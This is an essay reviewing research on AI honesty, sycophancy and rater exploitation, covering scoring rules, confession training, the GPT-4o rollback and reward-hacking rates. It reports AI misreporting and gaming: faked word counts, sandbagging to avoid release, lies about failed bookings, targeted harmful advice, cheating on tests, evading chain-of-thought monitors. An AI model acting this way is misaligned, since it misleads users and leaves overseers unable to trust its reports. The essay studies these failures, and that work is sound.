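In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace confident falsehoods to ordinary causes, one of which is that some facts follow no pattern. Nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday, so a model that has seen the date only once has little to go on. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pre-trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could still avoid these errors by saying it doesn't know.

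The other cause is grading, which discourages models from saying "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. Suppose two models can correctly answer the same 70 questions out of 100. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 30, while the second guesses and gets six of them right. The second model scores 76 and the first scores 70, even though the second gave 24 false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, an AI judge scores answers from 1 to 10, and the scoring instructions suggest that "I don't know" may earn less than a passable answer containing made-up facts.

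The same reasoning extends to human approval. Let *p* be the policy's chance of being right, *a* the share of right answers that raters approve, *f* the share of wrong answers they approve (the false positive rate), and *u* the share of "I don't know" replies they approve. Guessing earns more approval than abstaining when

p × a + (1 − p) × f > u

Right-or-wrong grading is the case where *a* is 1 and the other two are 0, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Suppose instead that raters approve 80% of right answers and half of all "I don't know" replies. The policy's best choice then depends on how many wrong answers get past them:

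| Wrong answers approved | Guessing pays when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|
| 0% | above 62.5% |
| 40% | above 25% |
| 60% | any value, even zero |

If training makes a model's wrong answers more convincing, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, it also weakens the model's incentive to express uncertainty. Raters who catch more errors strengthen that incentive, even if no one asks them to reward honesty.

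### Charging for wrong answers

The repair that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 3. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering. This is positive only if *p* is above 75%. At 60% confidence, answering loses 0.6 points on average, so the model does better to abstain. At 90%, it gains 0.6. More generally, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above confidence *t*, which gives a penalty of 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for a threshold of 90%. (The paper lists the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

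Under this rule, the model that guessed in the earlier example would score 4 points (76 − 72), and the model that abstained would still score 70.

Some school examinations have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions for each question should state the confidence threshold for answering. A model can then answer more freely when the penalty for mistakes is small and more cautiously when it is large, and a single model can do best at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher will depend on the penalty.

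They also want the established benchmarks to adopt the rule, since another specialised honesty test would not outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. Otherwise, a developer who trains a model to abstain may see it fall in the rankings. The mathematical fix is simple, but it depends partly on the people who run the benchmarks.

Rewarding a model directly for abstaining can make it abstain too often. Bottman and Oblomkov, whose work on bug reports came up earlier, also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with a reward for saying "I don't know". Before this training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so if a right answer earns 1 point, answering earns more on average than abstaining as long as the reward for abstaining is below about 0.70. No run that kept to this limit collapsed into mostly abstaining. When the reward was high enough, the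 model ended up answering at most a fifth of the problems and skipping many that it could probably have solved.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A choice between answering and abstaining shows only whether a model's confidence is above a threshold. A developer can learn more by having the model state the probability that each answer is correct and rewarding it for accurate probabilities. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

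A poorly chosen reward can teach a model to exaggerate its confidence. Suppose a model states confidence *q* and loses points equal to the distance between *q* and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time would lose an average of 0.48 points by honestly stating 60%, but only 0.40 by stating 100%.

A proper scoring rule is one under which reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined it with the usual reward for correctness:

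reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a true chance *p* of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence is accurate. At *p* = 0.6, a policy that honestly states 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while one that claims certainty earns 0.20. The first term grows with *p*, so training also rewards the policy for finding the answer most likely to be right.

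Not every proper scoring rule preserves that second incentive. A logarithmic penalty, another common choice, punishes honest uncertainty so heavily that a model can score higher by deliberately giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence in it. Under that rule, an answer with a 10% chance of being right, reported with 10% confidence, scores −0.23 on average, while the absurd answer scores 0. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty never exceeds 1.

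Damani and colleagues tested their reward on a model with 7 billion parameters, using questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model would often lack the information it needed. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. The last two columns are averages over six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

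| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Trained for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training for correctness alone lowered the model's calibration error on the original task, but apparently only because the model was right more often. It was wrong 37% of the time and its calibration error was 0.37, as one would expect from a model that claimed near-certainty about almost everything. On the other tasks, where its accuracy hardly changed, its calibration error rose.

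Adding the calibration term nearly eliminated the gap on the original task and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other tasks, it roughly halved the original error but left an average gap of 21 points. The method also worked on mathematics problems, where calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.26 after ordinary training.

A model can have a small calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave every answer 62% confidence would have almost no calibration error on the original task, but its confidence wouldn't help a user decide which answers to check. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. The model trained only for correctness scored 0.50, the same as chance, while the model trained with the calibration term scored 0.69, a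 modest improvement.

A separate classifier trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right was almost as well calibrated as the combined method on the original task, with a calibration error of 0.07. However, it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on new tasks, and a developer would have to run two large models. Later work is extending the combined method. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

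These results support the defect view's second premise, about better supervision, but the reward depended on known answers. A proper scoring rule trains a model to report the probability of whatever event the grader records, and a human grader records approval. Suppose 70 out of 100 raters would approve the wrong answer of 90% in the medical example. A policy trained with the Brier score on those ratings would learn to give that answer with 70% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated to the raters' approval but far too high for a wrong answer about the disease.

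### Paying a model to report its own faults

Besides giving wrong answers, a model may ignore an instruction, exploit a gap in a test, or claim to have finished a task that it abandoned. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report such conduct.

After the model writes its main answer, a system message prompts it to produce a second output, which OpenAI calls a confession. In the confession, the model must list the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, assess whether the answer followed each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgments. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness, and nothing the model admits there changes the reward for its main answer.

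In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences to make them appear to comply, although the first has only 11 words. In its subsequent confession, the model reports that it missed the word counts.

Rewarding confessions separately from answers partly addresses Cotra's worry that penalties may teach a model to deceive only when it won't be caught. In confession training, a model that cheats and admits it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission. That removes one reason to hide the cheating, but it also means the method does nothing by itself to stop it, as OpenAI acknowledges. Developers still have to use the confessions to find and fix whatever rewarded the cheating. If they instead deducted points from an answer whenever the model confessed, the model would again have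 an incentive to hide its cheating.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it did nothing wrong. The share of faults it failed to confess would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half the cases, but 44% if it misbehaved in one in ten. OpenAI designed the tests to make misbehaviour common, which suggests the lower figure is closer, but the share can't be calculated from the average alone.

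A model that confessed to everything would also have a low rate of unconfessed faults. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, provide some evidence that this isn't what happened. They compared confessions about several kinds of misconduct before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had done nothing wrong, training made little difference, and most reports correctly claimed good behaviour or did not mention the fault. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say it had failed to meet an objective.

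Results appeared to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) by telling the model that a score above 50% would prevent its release. When Barak and colleagues read the reports, they found that most of the apparent failures were borderline. In those cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit. The missing reason is the most important part for a developer trying to tell an ordinary error from a strategic one.

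Other designs separate reporting from answering more fully. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the reporting function in an adapter, a small set of added weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the adapter cannot change how the model performs its tasks. The paper notes that confession training uses the same weights for both and could in theory make the model worse at its main task. It also cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which models trained to admit simple factual mistakes became more likely to admit hidden objectives.

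### When honesty and approval compete

OpenAI's most informative test combined the two incentives in a single training run. A weak AI judge scored both the answers and the confessions, on tasks with word-count limits like the one in the letter. The judge was bad at counting, so the policy could get high scores with false labels.

As training continued, the answers looked better to the weak judge, but a stronger evaluator found that they were getting worse. Over the same period, the model's confessions became more honest, until it admitted nearly all of its failures. Because the answers had become more misleading, a person who read only the answer would have been worse off than before training.

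Barak and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the expected reward for each output. Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the test. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. In the confession, the policy might also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a false report. But if it can show how it cheated and the judge accepts that account more than half the time, telling the truth has the higher expected reward. Checking an admitted fault is easier than searching a whole program for undisclosed ones.

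The outcome is less predictable when a model must choose between honesty and a safer reward within the same answer. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this using logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. A false claim that it did earned a reward, while the honest verdict earned one only if the model supported it with a valid derivation. In one setting, an honest attempt initially earned 92% as much on average as the false claim. When they trained the model with rewards set at that level from the start, the share of honest verdicts fell to between 4% and 15%, and after 160 steps it was still no higher than 47%.

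They then tried starting with a large reward for honesty and reducing it later. In three runs, the model remained at least 67% honest at the same final reward. The early training had made it better at producing valid derivations, so honest answers could still earn enough reward after the reduction. This suggests that a developer may get more from honesty training by doing it before the model has learned to pursue the competing reward.

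In an easier version of the puzzles, a probe of the model's internal activity could still identify the right verdict after the model had stopped giving it. Training had changed what the model reported without erasing the information.

OpenAI's experiment used an AI model as the judge, and Bottman and Oblomkov used automatic checks. Neither experiment measured whether honesty training would still work when people reward confidence or agreement. The confession experiment gives some reason to expect that separate rewards would help, but not that the main answer would become honest too.

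### Where the method reaches its limits

The argument that models do better by confessing honestly depends on how well the judge can check the confession. If the judge catches a concealed fault half the time and wrongly rejects an honest account of it 5% of the time, honesty succeeds 95% of the time and concealment only 50%. But if the fault is subtle and the judge would catch it only 2% of the time, concealment succeeds 98% of the time, while honesty still succeeds 95% of the time.

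A developer could reduce this problem by planting faults, much as the contractors who trained CriticGPT planted bugs. If a task contains a loophole the developer knows about, the judge can check whether the report mentions it. The method would still work only if honesty about planted loopholes carries over to ones nobody planted.

A model can also learn to express doubt because it pleases raters. A rater who values modesty may approve an answer because it opens with a warning that it could be wrong. Training would then add the warning to right and wrong answers alike, and it would no longer help users tell them apart. *Machine Bullshit* reported that weasel words increased after RLHF, which shows that approval training can make language vaguer even without a reward for honesty. Similarly, a confession could look candid because it lists many trivial shortcomings, while leaving out a serious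 one. Developers can detect empty hedging by checking whether the model expresses more doubt when it is wrong, as Damani and colleagues did, but this again requires known answers.

A model also cannot report an error that it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that almost all missed faults came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model did not recognise, and few from an attempt to mislead. This is reassuring about intent, but it leaves errors unreported where raters are least able to catch them. A model that has learned the wrong answer in the medical example may state it confidently, give a sincere-looking account of its work and confess nothing. Barak and colleagues point out that a model may also answer truthfully about the faults it is asked to consider without revealing a kind of fault that nobody thought to ask about.

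### What developers report about recent models

Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models describe clear progress. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the model did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. The measures covered invented facts, false premises in a user's question and giving way under pressure. The definition of honesty included calibration, meaning expressing suitable uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review of the report on a model released in May 2026, found that honesty had improved "quite a bit". Anthropic also reported fewer misleading claims of task success, but acknowledged that none of its evaluations specifically tested for gaming of the training process.

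These are comparisons with earlier models, so they don't show how often users encounter the fault. They also can't isolate the effect of honesty training, because developers change many things between models. Greenblatt's complaints about models overselling their work concerned the slightly older Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on long tasks that were hard to check.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which OpenAI monitors for misconduct. It also sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable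 in other settings.

A separate confession from the model is more valuable when its reasoning is less informative. In OpenAI's earlier experiments, confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning at all. But less informative reasoning leaves developers with one fewer record for checking whether a confession is complete.

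## How known faults have been corrected

Most of the repairs described so far were made in experiments. In April 2025, OpenAI had to correct sycophancy in ChatGPT itself, which 500 million people were using each week, and it published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained what had changed in training.

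The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a change in how ChatGPT used its memory of each user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.5 above a flattering answer, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.8 above the correction. If users' ratings get 20% of the weight, the correction still leads by 0.24. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.02. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight toward user approval would therefore produce sycophancy when combined, even though each looked harmless when tested separately.

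Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. But A/B tests measure approval and usage, which flattery can also raise. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process didn't test for sycophancy, and it hadn't asked the experts to look for it. It released the new version because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

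OpenAI withdrew the update after users reported the behaviour, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as hallucination and deception block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight in training.

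The episode supports the claim that developers can correct rater exploitation. OpenAI removed the faulty version within days, and its explanation involves a badly weighted reward but no plan by the model. However, the rollback only restored an older model. Neither account describes a retrained version that learned from the same user ratings without becoming sycophantic, or an experiment that isolated the effect of those ratings.

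The episode is much less encouraging about detection. The fault was blatant and appeared in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI already knew sycophancy was a risk. The quantitative tests still missed it, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch despite the experts' unease.

### Why feedback from users is easier to exploit

A paid rater usually follows written instructions and judges answers to somebody else's question. A user reacts to advice about their own life, often before learning whether it was good. User feedback costs the developer nothing and is useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a user who wants encouragement may reward it even when it is harmful.

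Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a policy normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But a policy that can see a user's history can learn to treat different users differently.

The researchers tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been safety-trained. Other language models played the users and rated its answers from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model toward the first group and away from the second. The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics.

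Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the model learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the software had returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model also told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that taking "a small hit" before a critic's visit was a great idea.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded such answers. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the personal-problem conversations susceptible and gave the model a short profile of each user. The model learned to give harmful advice to the susceptible users and behave normally with the rest. In one comparison, two users sent the same message about losing their temper at work and at home. The model praised the courage of the user whose profile described him as independent and told the user described as gullible that his staff and family were "weak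 and incompetent".

Even if every susceptible user received harmful advice, the overall rate would be only 2%, so an average over all users would barely reflect the harm. The model scored about the same on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of repair. The first was to mix in standard safety-training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful advice in the personal-problem conversations, but it improved the test results. On a test of whether a model gives way to a user's suggested answer, the score fell from 0.14 before any of this training to 0.06 after training with the added safety data (lower is better). A developer who relied on that test would have thought the model had become safer.

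The second repair used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the data before each round of training. This often helped, although none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. When a user wanted a film festival pass but worried about the subtitles, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. GPT-4o-mini often failed to recognise this kind of manipulation. Even where it caught most of the obvious harm, as in the political conversations, the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline examples that remained.

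These results can't show how often real users would be manipulated. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad answers in particular ways, the booking software always failed, and harmful decisions always turned out well for the user in the short term. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of this setup are unrealistic. Still, the booking experiment is a concrete case of what Cotra had warned about. Penalising a fault taught the model a version of it that was harder to catch, through trial and error and without any strategic intent.

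### Automated repair of ten named faults

Repairs may become much easier if AI systems can design them. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) reported that an automated agent had reduced sycophancy and other safety failures. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended the idea to ten failures.

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small model. The agents read the research literature, proposed methods and saw how each one scored. Each attempt could train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could not use a stronger model's answers as training data.

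Three of the ten failures closely resemble rater exploitation: sycophancy, reward hacking, and concealing uncertainty by answering confidently. Two others are related to it. In one, the model states something it knows to be false under user pressure, and in the other it makes claims that a source does not support. The remaining five are jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, social bias and privacy violations. None of the tests measured how often human raters approved wrong answers.

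Each failure had three to five tests that the agents tried to improve, and the result on each was

share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of its gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the results from each test with a geometric mean, which is low if any one result is low. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests gives 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. A method that fails to improve the score on one test gets zero.

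Across the ten failures, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked. The best method for correcting deception closed 82%. It trained the model to correct a false statement in a text and to accept a true one in an otherwise identical text, so that the model wouldn't learn to contradict whatever it read.

Sycophancy was harder to correct. The complete versions of the system closed only 23.3% and 29.4% of the sycophancy gap in tests where Chen and colleagues compared them with versions that had parts removed. Almost all the methods for this failure trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Training reduced sycophancy but left about three-quarters of the gap, whereas Greenblatt had guessed in 2023 that obvious sycophancy would go away if a developer trained against it. A larger model or more than half an hour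 of training might close more of the gap.

### Whether the fixes held outside the tests

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept a further test hidden from the agents. For sycophancy, this test was a set of conversations in which users repeatedly pressed a false assumption. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten of these tests, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

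Chen and colleagues also tested the methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents scenarios meant to provoke a fault. Another scores the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The selected methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure. But the winning deception method still averaged 5.7, though it had closed most of the gap on the original tests. A method from the middle of the rankings did about as well, at 5.4. For sycophancy, a separate search limited to unusual methods produced higher scores on the original tests, but its winner was barely better than the untrained model in Petri.

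Fixes aimed at a single test transferred worst to other tests. One group of agents worked only on Open Prompt Injection, which tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, and closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other tests of the same failure, the winning method closed the gap by 2.0% on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. A developer who fixes the sycophancy that one test measures may therefore leave other kinds unfixed.

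The repairs also lowered instruction-following scores for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and the reward-hacking fix lowered school mathematics scores by 10 points. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly harmed general ability, but their samples were so small that a drop in instruction-following usually had to exceed 11 to 13 points to count as clear harm.

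In a separate experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This data closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The result is harder to interpret because Petri provided both the score Sonnet 5 was trying to improve and the final measurement. The researchers also did not test whether any of their gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters for sycophancy because later training on biased ratings could bring it back.

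### Correcting a fault and preventing the next one

The study's first title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which describes the evidence fairly. Someone had already named each of the ten faults, collected examples and built several tests. A developer who has these can try many repairs and keep the ones that also work on new tests. The second premise of the defect view is strongest in these conditions.

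None of this helps with a fault that nobody has identified. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to improve without a test. They suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation of systems will have, and building software that can turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. The second proposal would speed up repairs, but someone would still have to notice the first examples.

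Automating the research could also give developers false confidence. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems may produce convincing alignment research with serious undetected errors, even if no system is trying to sabotage it. They expect this mainly in research that people find hard to check. Chen and colleagues chose failures with established tests partly to avoid that problem.

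To catch faults that no one has named yet, a developer has to look at what a model does without deciding in advance what to count. OpenAI's plan to listen more to its expert testers would help, and so would releasing a model to volunteers first. If a fault affects 2% of users, a group of 100 randomly chosen volunteers has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. But in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the affected users gave the harmful advice a thumbs-up, so someone else would have to read their conversations to find the problem.

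## Whether the errors shrink as models improve

Developers replace their models every few months, so a fix that works on one model may not be enough for the next. Testing the third premise, that the errors don't outgrow the fixes, requires tracking how often a model is wrong, how often raters miss its wrong answers, and whether it makes the same mistake each time. An improvement in one can hide the fact that another has gotten worse.

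### Fewer errors that are harder to see

Suppose an older model gives wrong answers to 20% of questions, and raters miss 20% of those errors. A newer model is wrong only 5% of the time, but its mistakes are more convincing, so raters miss 80% of them.

| Per 100 answers | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong, and raters notice | 16 | 1 |
| Wrong, and raters don't notice | 4 | 4 |

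Users receive just as many undetected mistakes from the newer model as from the older one, but a developer who counts the mistakes raters report sees a 94% drop. Training on those ratings also discourages the remaining mistakes less strongly. If raters approve every right answer, right answers from the older model earn 0.80 more approval on average than wrong ones, compared with only 0.20 more for the newer model.

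Lower error rates also support the defect view, because raters can miss only the errors a model makes. If the newer model were wrong only 2% of the time, at most 2% of its answers could be both wrong and undetected, however persuasive they were. On a fixed set of tasks, a low enough error rate would solve the problem even if raters got no better. But people give better models harder work, and the error rate on that work may be much higher.

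### Comparing successive models

Some early results suggested that larger models were more sycophantic. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tested how often Google's PaLM models repeated a user's opinion on questions without an objectively correct answer. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion-parameter model, and by a further 10.0% at 540 billion. The tests came from Perez and colleagues (2022), who had found that RLHF increased sycophancy in Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters.

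These findings are now mainly of historical interest. As the 2023 paper's title indicates, simple synthetic training data reduced the sycophancy. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) later found the opposite relationship with size. When small open models scored images of fantasy characters, the larger ones were less sycophantic (a correlation of −0.96), though the reported p-value implies that the correlation covers only six models.

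Size is also a poor substitute for generation, because developers change the training data and rewards from one model to the next. A fairer comparison gives successive models the same test. Anthropic has one consisting of impossible coding problems, where no honest solution can pass and a model must either admit failure or cheat. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, and the website All Things How give these rates of cheating:

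| Model | No special instruction | Instructed not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Both sources give the same figures for Opus 4.6, which suggests the test hadn't changed. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, so here a much more capable model cheated less. Opus 4.7 cheated as often as Opus 4.6 by default but followed the instruction far better.

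All six rates are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if each model had made only 40 attempts. If so, the difference between 45% and 37.5% is three attempts and could easily be chance, but the fall from 37.5% to 12.5% probably isn't.

The comparison is hard to extend to other models. Anthropic (2025) corrected its figures for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the impossible-task test after publishing them, so anyone using the original report would start from the wrong baseline. The company's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 has no separate section on the test.

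That report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), instead compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 in a broad audit. AI investigators ran about 3,200 simulated sessions with each model, and Mythos 5 scored each model's behaviour. Opus 5 misled users about as often as the other three or less often. It did much better at not deceiving users, not omitting important facts and disclosing its own bad or lazy work. Anthropic had also found hallucination and sycophancy "markedly improved" in Sonnet 5 over Sonnet 4.6.

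Confident error was the main exception. Opus 5 was more accurate than Opus 4.8 but made slightly more false factual claims. This can happen when a model guesses more often instead of saying "I don't know", as in the earlier example of the two models.

Anthropic also reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes and found a surprising number in which the model was unsure but answered confidently. In one, a puzzle about a folded cube, the model chose option B in its private reasoning because B seemed the typical answer, but its reply to the user claimed that only one option kept the diagonals consistent. In a rarer kind of case from internal monitoring, the model calculated 3,300, which wasn't among the options, so it chose 3,600 and left out a figure that would have exposed the mismatch. A rater who saw only the final answer would have had little chance of noticing either problem.

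The audit's scores depend on its mix of scenarios, so Anthropic recommends using them mainly to compare models within the same audit. A score from a 2025 report can't be compared directly with one from 2026. The audit also counts only the faults that Mythos 5, one of the models being compared, can recognise. In the earlier example, it would measure the fall from 16 to 1, not the fall from 20 to 5. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags as its predecessor has the same limitation.

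Independent tests of OpenAI's models are less encouraging. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 post, quotes METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to reward hack in 1% to 2% of its task attempts. In June 2026, METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The two reports are evidence against a steady decline, though they do not show how much the rate rose.

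The post also argues that many recent exploits would have been too difficult for models from before 2024. In one of METR's tests, OpenAI's o1-preview failed to speed up a fine-tuning script, then made the script copy an existing model and add random noise so that the result would look newly trained. A better model can therefore make fewer of the old mistakes while becoming capable of new ones. The post leaves open whether the rate of exploits keeps rising once a model is capable of them.

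Together, these comparisons moderately support the third premise for faults that developers already measure, at least in Anthropic's models. They provide little evidence about how many mistakes people miss, because none of them tested human raters.

### Whether the remaining errors are consistent

A developer can catch some mistakes by asking a model the same question several times and looking for disagreement. This works only if the mistakes vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how much they do. Their framework splits a model's error into two parts:

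error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across repeated attempts, and variance is the part that changes. The main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and it approaches 1 as the errors become more scattered.

Suppose two models each answer a four-option question ten times, and the right answer is A. With squared error, one of the versions that the researchers used, the calculation gives:

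| Ten answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 A, 6 B | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| 4 A, 2 B, 2 C, 2 D | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |

Both models are wrong six times in ten. Taking the most common answer makes the first model wrong every time but corrects the second.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence rose with longer reasoning or more actions in every setting they measured.

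Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To test this, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but errors were clearly less consistent in the longer half. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore cannot explain the pattern, but something else about the questions might. Some may allow only one plausible short argument but several plausible long ones, in which case longer attempts would give more varied answers whichever model produced them.

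The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues separately trained small networks to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers take this as a sign that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

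The "Hot Mess" paper concludes that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail inconsistently, as in an industrial accident, than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this conclusion relies on two meanings of "incoherent". In ordinary language, an incoherent agent can't carry out a plan. By the paper's measure, a model that almost never fails is highly incoherent if its few failures vary, and a broken model that always gives the same output is perfectly coherent. The measure therefore can't show how dangerous a capable model would be.

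The post also argues that consistency stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments, and that a model hiding its aims could look harmless but "incoherent" while people were measuring it. One commenter added that the best strategy in many games is partly random, so a perfect player could be classed as incoherent. Another defended the small-network experiment as weak evidence that models learn the right target first.

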